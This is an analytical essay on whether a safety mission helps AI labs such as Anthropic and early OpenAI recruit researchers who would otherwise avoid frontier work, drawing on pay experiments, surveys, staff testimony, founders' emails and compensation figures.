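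The design also excluded the people who matter most to the claim about safety labs, those who would consider the work only for a good cause. All 1,103 people had replied to an advertisement for data entry before they heard anything about charity, which let the economists control who saw the message. Burbano's workers were likewise already looking for paid tasks online. Both studies measured how much a message helps one employer compete for people in an existing labour market. Neither followed the extra applicants to see whether they would otherwise have done the same work for another company, so neither can supply the share of entrants (e) in the earlier formula.

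### Whether higher pay attracts less motivated people

A safety lab that raises its pay to compete with Meta may start to attract people who care only about the money. Governments face the same problem when they hire for public service, and two field experiments have tested whether higher pay has this effect.

In 2011 Mexico's government was recruiting community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. Their job was to find out what local people lacked and report it to the federal government. The programme advertised the job at 106 recruitment sites and randomly assigned each site a monthly wage of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi 2013, *Strengthening State Capabilities*).

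They begin with a simple model in which higher pay can either raise or lower the average motivation of applicants. A person applies if the wage plus the value she places on public service is at least as much as she expects to earn elsewhere. If motivation is unrelated to earning power, a higher wage brings in people who care less about the work, because the pay now makes the job worth taking for them. A higher wage can instead bring in people who care more if the most motivated people could also earn much more elsewhere.

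Suppose three AI researchers value working for a safety mission at $100,000, $200,000 and $300,000 a year, and other employers offer them $300,000, $600,000 and $900,000 respectively. They would accept no less than $200,000, $400,000 and $600,000 from a safety lab. A lab that pays $250,000 would get only the researcher who values the mission least, while one that pays $650,000 would get all three. Low pay would screen out the most committed people in this case, the opposite of what many would expect.

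The Mexican results look more like this case than the pessimistic one. Applicants at the better-paid sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and scored higher on an intelligence test. They also scored at least as high on a questionnaire measuring motivation for public service, which asked how far they agreed with statements about civic duty, compassion and self-sacrifice. The better-paid sites drew about 26% more applicants, but the difference was not statistically significant.

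The questionnaire is the weak point, because people applying for a public service job have an obvious reason to sound public-spirited. Dal Bó and colleagues argue that this didn't distort the comparison, because applicants signed an honour code and gave contact details for previous employers, and the pattern of answers showed no sign of manipulation. Applicants to a frontier lab have more money at stake and probably know what the lab hopes to hear. A lab that measured commitment in its interviews could easily conclude that higher pay had done no harm when it had only attracted people who were better at faking commitment.

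Higher pay also helped to fill the posts. Among applicants who were offered jobs, the share who ended up in post was about 35% higher where the pay was 33% higher. Together with the larger number of applicants, this implies that raising pay by 1% would increase the number of people hired by about 2%. That figure is not an estimate of s in the earlier formula for the refill rate, because s measures how many more people would do the work for any employer, while the Mexican figure is for a single employer and includes people it would win from others. Few applicants had to leave another job, though, since only 14% were employed when they applied.

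The chosen applicants were also less willing to take jobs in municipalities that were far away, had more drug violence or were less developed. Higher pay narrowed this recruitment gap. The result supports the idea that many people who refuse a job would take it for higher pay, and that an employer people dislike can recruit some of them this way. However, a researcher's moral objection to a lab isn't the same as a fear of drug cartels.

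Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, varied career prospects rather than pay. During a nationwide recruitment drive for a new health care job in Zambia, they tested what happened when the government presented the job as a way to advance a career. This attracted people who were less inclined to help others, but only among the less talented applicants. At the top of the pool, the additional applicants were more talented and just as public-spirited, and these were the ones the government hired. Ashraf and colleagues report that these recruits did more work and drew more people to health facilities, and that child malnutrition fell by 25%.

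The Zambian result depended on how the government chose among the applicants. If it had hired them at random, the offer of a career would have brought in some people who cared less about patients. A frontier lab that hires only a few of its applicants could probably also raise its pay without losing commitment, if it can recognise ability.

The two experiments weaken the argument that a safety lab must pay less to keep its staff committed. They also make it harder to infer commitment from a pay cut, because well-paid recruits may care just as much as badly paid ones. But a raise of one third for a Mexican public servant is very different from a pay package worth several times what a researcher could earn elsewhere. At some point, the money could attract people who can pass any test but have no interest in safety.

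### What AI researchers say they would refuse

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked about military work. In 2020 Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page published a survey of AI professionals in American industry for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Most respondents were positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the US Department of Defense. Respondents were more willing if a project had a humanitarian use. Many apparently objected to particular uses of the technology rather than to the employer as a whole.

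Baobao Zhang and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. They were less opposed to other military work, especially on logistics. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies to develop AI in the public interest, but little in Facebook, now Meta.

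These answers show that many researchers have moral views about who should build AI and for what purpose, but not how many would turn down a job over those views. Someone can distrust Facebook and still work there for the pay, the colleagues or the chance to publish, and Facebook employed many well-known AI researchers at the time. A strong majority of Zhang's respondents also thought the field should prioritize safety research more. If concern about safety is that common, it isn't enough to identify the smaller group who would refuse to work for a lab without a safety mission.

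The surveys are also old. Zhang and colleagues collected their answers in 2019, before Anthropic existed and before ChatGPT made large language models a mass-market product. Since then, a researcher's choice has become less about whether to work for the military and more about which of several companies should build very powerful AI. There doesn't seem to be a more recent survey of which frontier labs AI researchers would refuse to join.

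A useful survey would ask each researcher for the lowest pay she would accept from each frontier lab, including those she dislikes, and what she would do if no lab had a safety mission. With those answers, an economist could estimate how many of a safety lab's staff are entrants, and how that number changes as rivals raise their offers. But the answers would be hypothetical, and as Burbano points out, such answers often differ from what people do when the choice is real, especially when the choice lets them look generous. For example, a researcher can easily say she would refuse $5 million from Meta if Meta has never offered it.

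The bias could also run the other way. Some people who say they would work anywhere might not want to explain the job to their friends once they had an offer. Turning down a real offer is better evidence than a survey answer, though it doesn't make someone an entrant.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen AI firms signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Few AI firms present themselves mainly as safety companies, so the spread of signatories suggests that people who worry about AI also work at firms that don't present themselves that way. The signatories' concern was not enough to make them refuse their jobs or leave them.

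The letter can't show how many people did refuse, because everyone who signed it works for an AI company and anyone who stayed out of the industry on principle is missing. Some signatories may have started to worry only after they joined, when leaving meant giving up unvested shares and a team they liked. Others may think they can do more good from the inside. Signing a letter alongside a thousand colleagues is also much easier than resigning, and the total doesn't show how many signatories work at Anthropic or another lab with a safety mission.

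Even so, the letter suggests that a safety lab might find many of its recruits among worried employees of other labs. They already have the right skills, and a safety mission is likely to appeal to them. But most of the capabilities researchers Anthropic hired from this group would be displaced hires.

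## What recruiters, founders and staff say

Surveys don't show which labs AI researchers would refuse to join, but people at the labs have talked about how they hire and why they joined. Nearly all of this testimony concerns Anthropic, and much of it comes from people who benefit if others believe the company's mission attracts staff. It may still be true, but its reliability depends on who is speaking and how much they could have seen for themselves.

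### Recruiters

The fullest account from a recruiter is SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), an interview with Nick Lewis, who ran worldwide recruitment of Anthropic's sales and other commercial staff. Lewis said the company was "comfortable turning away even top-tier talent" who did not share its mission and values. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, offered this as a lesson for start-ups that cannot outbid larger companies.

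Recruiters seldom boast about turning good candidates away, so Lewis's remark deserves some weight. But he gave no figures, and the remark is also good advertising, because people tend to want jobs that are hard to get. He was in a position to describe a policy that covers every applicant, but he may have seen little of how it worked with researchers. This matters because a good saleswoman whom Anthropic turns away probably goes on to sell another company's software, which makes no difference to frontier research.

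Lewis said that the engineering teams that make Anthropic's models run efficiently at large scale had successfully hired new graduates with strong fundamentals and "a passion for pushing the boundaries of AI capabilities". He said the alignment science team occasionally took beginners with a deep interest in AI safety. A graduate whose passion is making models more capable would probably have been just as happy at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

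Rejecting applicants would raise the share of entrants among hires only if it mostly removed people who would work anywhere. Suppose 100 able researchers apply, and ten are entrants who would refuse every other frontier lab. If the company rejects 20 of the other 90 over its mission, and none of the ten, the share of entrants rises from 10% to 12.5%. To reach 50%, it would have to reject 80 of the 90. A company that nearly tripled its workforce in a year is unlikely to have been that selective.

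In Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (August 2026), an unnamed executive recruiter with no particular lab to promote put researchers' moves down partly to money and partly to "some ego about changing the world". The recruiter was speaking about leading AI researchers in general, and any frontier lab can offer them the chance to change the world. According to the article, top researchers also say they care about computing power, influence over what their company builds, and the freedom to follow their own technical approach.

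### The culture interview

Every applicant to Anthropic has a culture interview. Lewis said interviewers must have worked at the company for at least 30 days and completed training in several stages. Mills (2026) adds in *Scoop*, a report for Axios, that interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script. They ask candidates, among other things, to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

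One anonymous applicant told Mills about an interview question in which Anthropic abandons its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fall to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. The interview script was loose, which could explain the difference.

Two former employees told Mills that the question about the shares had not been part of the interview. This doesn't contradict the applicant, because interviewers may have started asking it after those two left. Posts on Blind, a site where people discuss employers anonymously, suggest that candidates were already being asked it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, has said that the company has had a culture interview "since day one".

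An applicant's answer may help show whether she would go along with a decision to stop, but it is weak evidence of whether she would have refused a job at OpenAI. In the earlier example, Ana, who slightly preferred the safety lab to its rival, and Tom, who would not work for any other frontier lab, could both give excellent answers.

Anthropic has also seldom had to make the sacrifice in the question. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Daniela Amodei said that safety and revenue conflict less than people expect, because most of the company's revenue comes from businesses, which don't want unsafe models. She thought this was changing, because models were improving faster than the company could work out their risks. Mills gives two cases in which Anthropic may have given up revenue on principle: it refused to let the US military use its technology without restriction,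 and it limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks. But she notes that neither clearly cost the company money on balance.

Candidates can also learn from accounts of other people's interviews to be less frank about money. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would not be happy if the shares became worthless, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". The candidate had also said they wanted to do good while building a business that could last.

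According to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), some applicants spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. Aline Lerner, who founded an interview preparation company, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it raises a salary by $200,000. At those figures, $4,000 of coaching pays for itself on average within a year, before tax, if it raises the chance of an offer by two percentage points.

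Some of that coaching covers the technical rounds, and some covers the culture interview. Exponent, which sells interview preparation, warns that interviewers may say there is no right answer while they assess the candidate's values, sometimes with several minutes of follow-up on one question. It lists AI safety and moral conflicts at work among the main themes. In another commercial guide, *Anthropic Culture Interview (questions and prep)*, Pelaez calls the interview arguably harder than the technical rounds, though companies that sell preparation have a reason to make it sound difficult.

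Long follow-up questions are harder to rehearse than a single answer, so the interview probably screens out some people who have never thought about the risks of AI. It is less likely to catch someone who spent two weeks thinking about them because they wanted the job.

### Founders

Dario Amodei has said publicly that Meta could not buy his staff's commitment to the mission, but he may be less sure in private about newer staff. One anonymous source told Axios that he had expressed concern about new people coming for the money rather than the mission. The account is second-hand, and a chief executive might not mind seeing it in print, since it suggests that he cares more about the mission than money. But if he is right, the culture interview is letting these people through.

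Fore turned this into a worry about keeping committed employees once they are rich. The original version, about recruits, is more relevant to whether the mission attracts people. Anthropic has grown so fast that more than four in five of its staff in September 2026 had been there less than two years. A researcher who came mainly for the money would probably have gone to whichever lab offered the most.

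Anthropic's founders have the strongest claim to have acted on principle. Daniela Amodei told a Stanford audience that in leaving OpenAI to put safety first, they were "running towards something versus running away from something". She also said all seven founders had worked on a combination of capabilities, safety and policy at OpenAI. They were already part of the frontier workforce, so they would count as entrants only if they would otherwise have given up capabilities work. She did not say they would have. She explained that it was easier to build what they wanted in a new company.

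Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, has described the recruiting advantage as part of a strategy. In 80,000 Hours' 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that if a company gains recruits by seeming responsible, its rivals come under pressure to be more responsible too. His own decision to work at Anthropic shows that a safety lab can hire people who are very worried about AI. He called the situation terrifying and said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development. But unlike most model builders, he came from running a philanthropic foundation, and he said that many of the drawbacks of working at Anthropic would have affected him whether or not he took the job.

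### Researchers who build the models

Nick Joseph, who led model training at Anthropic when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2024, comes closest to the recruit the claim describes. He had planned to do a PhD in economics and work on global poverty. During an internship at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, colleagues told him he should worry about AI instead. He thought they were crazy, argued with them and others for a few years, and eventually gave in. He then worked on computer vision at Vicarious, a company that had set out to build general AI, until 80,000 Hours urged him to work on safety sooner. OpenAI rejected him twice before hiring him for its safety team.

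He spent about eight months at OpenAI, mostly studying how models that write code would progress, because he thought they could be a first step towards AI that improves itself. Then the leaders of the safety team left, most of them to start Anthropic, and he followed because he shared their values and mission. Safety had been his main reason for being at OpenAI. But at Anthropic everyone was building the systems needed to train models, and he found he was best at making those systems run faster. He later took over the pre-training team when it had five members.

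A man who joined Anthropic for safety reasons ended up running one of the most important capabilities teams in the industry. If Anthropic had not existed, he might well have stayed in safety research, which would make him an entrant, someone the company drew into capabilities work. He might also have moved into it anyway at OpenAI, where he was already working on code models. He has not said which is more likely. The argument about AI's dangers first drew him into the field, and he accepted it before Anthropic existed.

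Joseph's account also suggests that a shared mission makes people more productive. He said five people who trust one another and share a goal can achieve far more than five people working separately. Soon after Joseph joined, Tom Brown, a founder who had worked on training GPT-3 at OpenAI, put an eight-hour meeting in Joseph's calendar and let him watch while Brown wrote code. Colleagues can work like this at any company, so the mission may be only part of the reason.

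Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic's pre-training team in May 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he was to help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research, which is capabilities work. In his announcement, reproduced by Daring Fireball (2026), he wrote that the next few years at the frontier of language models will be "especially formative" and that he was excited to return to research and development, but he did not mention safety.

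Karpathy had left OpenAI in 2024 to start an education company, Eureka Labs. If he would otherwise have stayed at Eureka, he is an unusually valuable entrant. But he had helped to found OpenAI and later returned to work there, so he is unlikely to have objected to it on principle for most of his career. There is also no sign that Anthropic's mission brought him back. In the earlier formula, he would belong to the share of entrants that an ordinary lab would also attract (e0). However, his short public post may leave out some of his motives.

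In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) says he left theoretical physics because the field had gone many years without new experiments and offered young people too few chances. He chose AI over quantum computing, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on the research that led to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He was excited to see his work immediately improve a frontier model. He recommends Anthropic to other physicists as one of the best places to start in AI, but doesn't cite safety as a reason he joined.

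Yao was new to machine learning, and roughly half of Anthropic's technical staff had no background in it. Joseph said in 2024 that a "shockingly large number" of the company's people had come from physics. Yao's account suggests that the work and the training attracted him, and another lab could have offered both.

In September 2025 he moved to Google DeepMind. He estimated that about 40% of his reason for leaving was his strong disagreement with Anthropic's public statements about China, particularly its description of the country as an "adversarial nation". He said he could not explain the rest without revealing internal information. He also wanted experience of more than one lab. A company that takes public positions on how the world should handle AI will put off some researchers, so any count of the people its mission attracts should subtract those who leave or never apply because of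 those positions.

All three men have worked at a rival frontier lab, before or after Anthropic, though Joseph did so as a safety researcher. None of them says he would have refused to do capabilities work anywhere else. Three people can't represent thousands of staff, but staff who spoke to SignalFire for a separate report also gave reasons unrelated to safety, praising Anthropic's intellectual debate and the autonomy it gives researchers (Fortune, 2025).

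### Researchers who work on safety

Safety researchers are more likely to say that they chose Anthropic for its attitude to risk. Nicholas Carlini left a large company because, he said, it prevented him from doing his research. In *Career update*, he writes that he considered starting a non-profit or going into academia, but thought that people at Anthropic cared about the same safety problems he did and would let him work on them. He admits that he received special treatment and doesn't know whether others would get the same assurances.

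His choice nearly fits the claim, since he could easily have spent the next few years outside the frontier labs. But he joined to do safety research, so he adds to capabilities work only if his results make models more capable or he later changes jobs.

In *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, a safety researcher concedes that the company's capabilities work does harm, for example by increasing competition between labs. The researcher was impressed, though, that Anthropic had left a good deal of this work unpublished. Being pessimistic about AI, the researcher also favoured risky bets, such as building leading models to study them and gain influence over other labs. Someone who reasons this way can accept colleagues' capabilities work without wanting to do any.

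But safety staff sometimes do capabilities work. Joseph said that early in the development of Claude 3 Opus, his team had no one free for a critical research project. He asked for help from Ethan Perez, who led some of Anthropic's safety research, and Perez and most of his team worked on the project for two weeks. Joseph found this reassuring because it showed that the safety team also wanted Anthropic to stay at the frontier. Critics would see it as safety recruits speeding up AI. Counting hires by job title leaves out this kind of work, so a safety mission may bring in more capabilities labour than the number of capabilities researchers suggests.

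Staff in both kinds of job usually own shares. In the discussion below *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an employee writes that the risk of losing money if the company does worse has only a tiny influence on their thinking, and accepts that readers may not believe this. Another commenter suggests that a warning about AI may be more credible from someone who would lose money if people heeded it. That is a fair point about warnings, but it doesn't apply to employees' explanations of why they joined, because they lose nothing by saying that the mission attracted them.

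### People who said no

Some of the people most worried about AI would refuse capabilities work at Anthropic too. In the interview with Joseph, Rob Wiblin said the writer Zvi Mowshowitz strongly opposes taking any job that advances the most powerful models, especially at a leading company, though Wiblin thought Mowshowitz was probably more sympathetic to Anthropic than to any other lab. One engineer considering a security job at Anthropic wrote on AI safety forums that he would not take any role in which the company might push him into capabilities work.

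Someone who joins Anthropic because of its mission therefore has to be worried enough to turn down OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not so worried that she turns down Anthropic. Such people surely exist, but those with the strongest objections to the industry are the least likely to be among them. Others accept jobs at several labs and become disillusioned later. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic before he accused them of putting competition ahead of safety.

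Journalists and podcasts interview prominent staff about why they joined Anthropic, but seldom ask other researchers why they chose not to work at any frontier lab. Without accounts from people who stayed away, it is hard to tell how many researchers would refuse all frontier labs, how many would make an exception for a safety lab, and whether Anthropic has already hired most of those who would make an exception.

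Someone in a capabilities job could settle their own case by saying "I would otherwise not be doing this work", but none of the staff named here says it. Joseph comes closest, because he went into AI for the sake of safety. But when Wiblin asked whether Anthropic was fuelling a race, Joseph imagined everyone there moving to the other labs and guessed that the industry would not become slower or much more cautious. In that scenario, all his colleagues are displaced hires, who would work at another lab if Anthropic did not exist.

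The silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worried capabilities researcher has a reason not to say that she would otherwise be teaching physics. She would be admitting that Anthropic's mission led her to help speed up a technology she considers dangerous. It is more comfortable to say that someone else would have done the job. A recruiter has the opposite incentive, since every researcher who would not have joined another lab is a success for him. The researchers are best placed to know what they would otherwise have done, but they also have the most reason to play down the difference Anthropic made to their careers.

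## OpenAI's early years as an earlier case

OpenAI used its mission to recruit researchers for five years before Anthropic existed. As a non-profit, it had to publish what it paid its top staff, and a lawsuit later made public its founders' messages to one another about hiring. These records let us compare what OpenAI paid a few early recruits with the offers they turned down.

Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit purpose, and a jury rejected his claim in May 2026, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines the emails from the court documents with those OpenAI posted itself. Its compiler checked every email for accuracy, but the collection may leave out important messages because each side was trying to win its case when it released them.

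### A mission written for researchers

In May 2015 Altman asked Musk whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought someone would almost certainly build advanced AI and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He expected to attract many of the field's top 50 people. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

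Three days before the launch in December 2015, Musk sent Altman a draft opening for the announcement and told him its whole point was to attract top talent. In the draft, Musk acknowledged that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, and hoped that the best researchers would care more about the goal and the structure.

OpenAI's early mission was broader than Anthropic's. At the launch, Fortune (2015) described a plan to fund research for non-commercial use. The founders also promised to spread the benefits of AI widely and to share their work. A recruit might have cared about any of these goals without worrying that AI could end in catastrophe.

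Sutskever also saw the promise to share research as a way to recruit. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded a message arguing that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous. The copy published by Internal Tech Emails is signed "Demis", so the message probably came from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Sutskever replied within the hour that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

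Both published copies of the email have this wording. In a 2024 post about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI quoted the passage in its main text but stopped just before the words about recruitment.

Sutskever may well have believed in openness for other reasons, and his reason for giving it up later was a safety argument. OpenAI also didn't keep the plan entirely to itself. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer for a Wired fact checker saying that giving away all research was best for now but might not be once the technology became dangerous. Still, in the email Sutskever treated part of the mission as a recruiting advantage that OpenAI would later drop. Researchers who had accepted less money to join because of the openness would then have been working for a lab with a different mission.

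### What the early recruits turned down

OpenAI's first offers, in November 2015, were for $175,000 a year plus a 0.25% share in each group of start-ups that Y Combinator backed while the recruit worked at OpenAI. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers" and was cornering people at a conference. He told Musk he thought the staff were all motivated by the mission, but he wanted to raise their pay anyway to show that OpenAI would look after them. The next day OpenAI raised everyone's pay by $100,000 a year and asked them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

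Brockman's February 2016 email is the fullest record of rival offers. Metz's New York Times report, *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (2018), adds some researchers' 2016 pay, taken from OpenAI's tax filing. The figure for the offer Sutskever refused comes from his May 2026 testimony, as reported in Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026).

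| Researcher | OpenAI's pay or offer | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | More than $1.9 million in 2016 | $6 million a year at Google |
| Wojciech Zaremba | $275,000 a year plus start-up shares | About $1.25 million a year at Facebook (a verbal offer) |
| John Schulman | $275,000 a year plus start-up shares | $250,000 a year at DeepMind, perhaps $300,000 after bargaining |
| Ian Goodfellow | More than $800,000 for March to December 2016 | About $765,000 a year in his existing job at Google |
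| Andrew Tulloch | Standard offer of $175,000 plus a $125,000 target bonus | $800,000 a year in his existing job at Facebook |

Sutskever's pay was below market only in that Google had offered him more. Metz reported that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Sutskever earned roughly four to six times that, while giving up about two-thirds of what he could have made. Zaremba's salary was below even the newcomers' range. The founding team could swap their start-up shares for a bonus of $125,000 a year. If the shares were worth that much, Zaremba also gave up about two-thirds of what he could have made.

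The other two recruits gave up little or nothing. After the raise, Schulman's salary alone was more than DeepMind had offered him. Goodfellow told OpenAI that money wasn't his main concern, though he wanted to be able to buy a house in the San Francisco area. Brockman planned to offer him the same terms as the founding team and wondered what would happen if Google started bidding. Musk replied that OpenAI should go higher and do whatever it took to get top people. OpenAI paid Goodfellow more than $800,000 for ten months, including a signing bonus. That total was more than he had been making at Google. He went back to Google after 11 months.

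Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut. Brockman asked Musk whether to tell him to join only if he was excited enough to accept the cut, and pointed out that others had given up more. An organization with a flat pay scale can lose sympathetic people like him if the lowest pay they would accept is slightly above the scale. Brockman thought OpenAI might have lost an intern because it paid $9,000 a month when Google's package was worth about $11,000.

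Some of the sacrifices were also smaller than the salaries suggest. Altman had told Musk from the start that the people working on the project should get "startup-like compensation if it works". Brockman estimated that $125,000 worth of Y Combinator shares might be worth $750,000 when the holder could sell them, after about eight years. During talks in 2017 about turning OpenAI into a company and dividing its shares, Brockman noted that Sutskever had in some ways contributed millions by leaving his earning potential behind at Google. A sacrifice for the mission had become relevant to how much of the company each person should own. Sutskever testified that his stake in OpenAI is now worth about $7 billion, far more than the Google money he turned down, though he could not have counted on that in 2015, when OpenAI had no shares to give.

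### What they would otherwise have done

Musk's welcome email on launch day went to eight people, not including Zaremba. Goodfellow joined in March 2016 and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel in June. What these 11 would have done without OpenAI is a matter of judgement, but some cases are fairly clear.

Sutskever, Schulman, Zaremba and Goodfellow all had jobs or offers at Google, DeepMind or Facebook, so they were very probably displaced hires. Sutskever and Zaremba took the largest known pay cuts of all the recruits. Andrej Karpathy and Diederik Kingma came from doctoral research on neural networks and could have joined a company or stayed in academia. Abbeel was on leave from a professorship at Berkeley and would probably have stayed there otherwise.

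The remaining four, Brockman, Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung and Pamela Vagata, were mainly engineers and company builders. Brockman, who had run technology at the payments company Stripe, is the most likely of them to have been new to frontier work. He was perhaps also the most valuable, since he did much of the recruiting. At least some of the others may have been new to frontier work too.

The 11 include four likely displaced hires, five possible entrants and two people who could belong in either group. Entrants could make up anything from a few of the 11 to more than half, which would be much higher than the 20% in the earlier worked example. But these are the founders and the famous hires. OpenAI employed 52 people in 2016, and the emails contain almost nothing about what other options the rest had.

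The entrants in this count also differ from the people in the usual claim about safety labs. Abbeel and Brockman count as entrants because they had other careers, and neither is known to have refused Google or Facebook on principle. A new lab with Musk's money and Sutskever as its research director might have recruited them without a mission. Musk offered to phone anyone who was hesitating, and he and Brockman gave the jury different accounts of how OpenAI had won Sutskever over, according to Local News Matters. Chris Nicholson, who ran an AI start-up, told Metz that a company that hires a star also hires everyone the star attracts. So several early recruits may have followed Sutskever, and he might have left Google for his own reasons.

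Universities were also closer to the frontier in 2015 than they are now. Sutskever explained in a June 2017 update that, until recently, large computer clusters had let companies run more experiments but not bigger ones, so an academic lab could still compete with Google. Training across hundreds of processors had since made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger. A student who joined OpenAI in 2015 instead of becoming a professor may have made little difference to frontier research at first. A few years later, the same choice would have made much more difference because professors could no longer do that research.

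Where people went after leaving OpenAI is another hint. By 2018 Goodfellow had returned to Google, Karpathy had gone to run AI at Tesla, and Abbeel and two other researchers had started a robotics company. All five stayed in AI, but only Goodfellow went to another frontier lab.

OpenAI's rivals seem to have coped with losing researchers to it. In January 2018 Karpathy sent Musk figures showing that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading machine learning conference and the strongest universities 20 to 30 each. Metz cited an estimate that 22,000 people worldwide could do serious AI research, about double the number a year earlier. That suggests Google could hire plenty of newcomers when someone left, though few of them could have replaced Sutskever.

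### How long the advantage lasted

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". To keep it, he wrote, the lab should try its best to remain a non-profit and put more effort into safety. In the same email he admitted that the lab was losing people "pretty much only" over pay. OpenAI had only 55 staff in July 2017, when Sutskever complained that too few smart people were trying out ideas.

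The mission did affect how OpenAI raised money. When it considered selling a digital currency to the public that month, Altman told Musk that the safety team had many concerns and that getting their agreement was important. OpenAI dropped the idea, though Musk also opposed it. In a later account of the dispute, OpenAI (2024) adds that its team didn't want to work at Tesla when Musk proposed a merger. This is a rare case of AI staff objecting to a particular employer, but the claim comes from a company defending itself in court, and Karpathy had already moved to Tesla.

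In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building advanced AI first. It also said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Recruits who accepted this argument had a reason to see capabilities work as part of the mission, as Anthropic's recruits later did.

The structure that was supposed to attract researchers lasted just over three years. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. Investors and staff could earn up to a fixed limit, set at 100 times the money put in for the first investors, and the non-profit would own anything beyond that. OpenAI said in the announcement that it needed billions of dollars, mainly for computing power and for "attracting and retaining talented people", whom it could now offer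 shares much like a start-up's. Staff had to sign an agreement that the charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

OpenAI had about 100 staff by then. Its founders had found that a mission could persuade a few people to take large pay cuts but was not enough to staff a growing lab while rivals kept raising their offers. This fits the earlier prediction that the saving per employee shrinks as a lab grows, though rising pay across the industry would have had the same effect.

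The seven people who founded Anthropic left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. One of them, Dario Amodei, had been its vice-president of research, according to Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*. The founders took with them some of the staff who cared most about safety, including Nick Joseph. A career record would show Joseph as a displaced hire because he was already at a frontier lab, but he had joined OpenAI because of its safety mission. Some of the people Anthropic hired from rivals may likewise have entered frontier AI work because of an earlier safety mission, and a count of entrants that starts in 2021 would miss them.

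In November 2023 the board, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman. According to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, hundreds of employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft made plans to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff. If many of them would really have moved to Microsoft, OpenAI's workforce by then included many people willing to work for an ordinary technology company. But the board took Altman back within days, so they never had to go. The employees also had shares to protect, and many may have thought the board was the greater danger to the mission. Sutskever signed the petition for Altman's return because he feared the company would be destroyed.

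Sutskever left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence. Safety was probably not his only reason, since he had spent months collecting evidence of what he considered Altman's dishonesty and had lost his board seat. Jan Leike, who had led a team with him on controlling AI more capable than people, resigned the same month and joined Anthropic. Leike complained that safety had come second to products at OpenAI. Schulman, the founder DeepMind had tried to hire in 2015, went to Anthropic that August. All three were choosing between labs, as most of OpenAI's first researchers had done.

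OpenAI now competes for researchers much as its rivals do, by offering shares in a company that investors valued at $852 billion in early 2026. In January 2026 it rehired three employees who had left to help found Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati (Fortune, 2026).

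## What Anthropic pays compared with its rivals

Some of OpenAI's first researchers are known to have turned down higher pay elsewhere. The evidence that Anthropic's staff did the same comes mostly from the summer of 2025, when Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to them. Anthropic has since had to publish accounts to sell shares to the public, and these show that it spends heavily on its employees. Whether anyone accepted less than a rival would have paid depends on when they joined and what they thought the shares would be worth.

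### What the accounts show

Anthropic's personnel costs in the third quarter of 2026 were $1.711 billion, or about $322,000 for each of its 5,300 employees, according to Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Roughly $1.1 billion of this was stock. At that rate, each employee costs Anthropic nearly $1.3 million a year, including about $460,000 in salary, benefits and other non-stock costs.

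A typical employee earns less than the $1.3 million average, because a few very large stock awards raise it. But the average also leaves out restricted stock units, which Anthropic awards in addition to options to buy shares at a fixed price. These units turn into shares once the holder has worked for long enough, but before the listing they also required the company's registration with the regulator to take effect. That had not happened by September, so the company had not yet counted the units as a cost. IBTimes UK reports that $23.7 billion of this expense was still to come on 30 June, over an average of about 2.1 years. Spread evenly, that is around $11 billion a year, or very roughly $2 million per employee on top of the $1.3 million.

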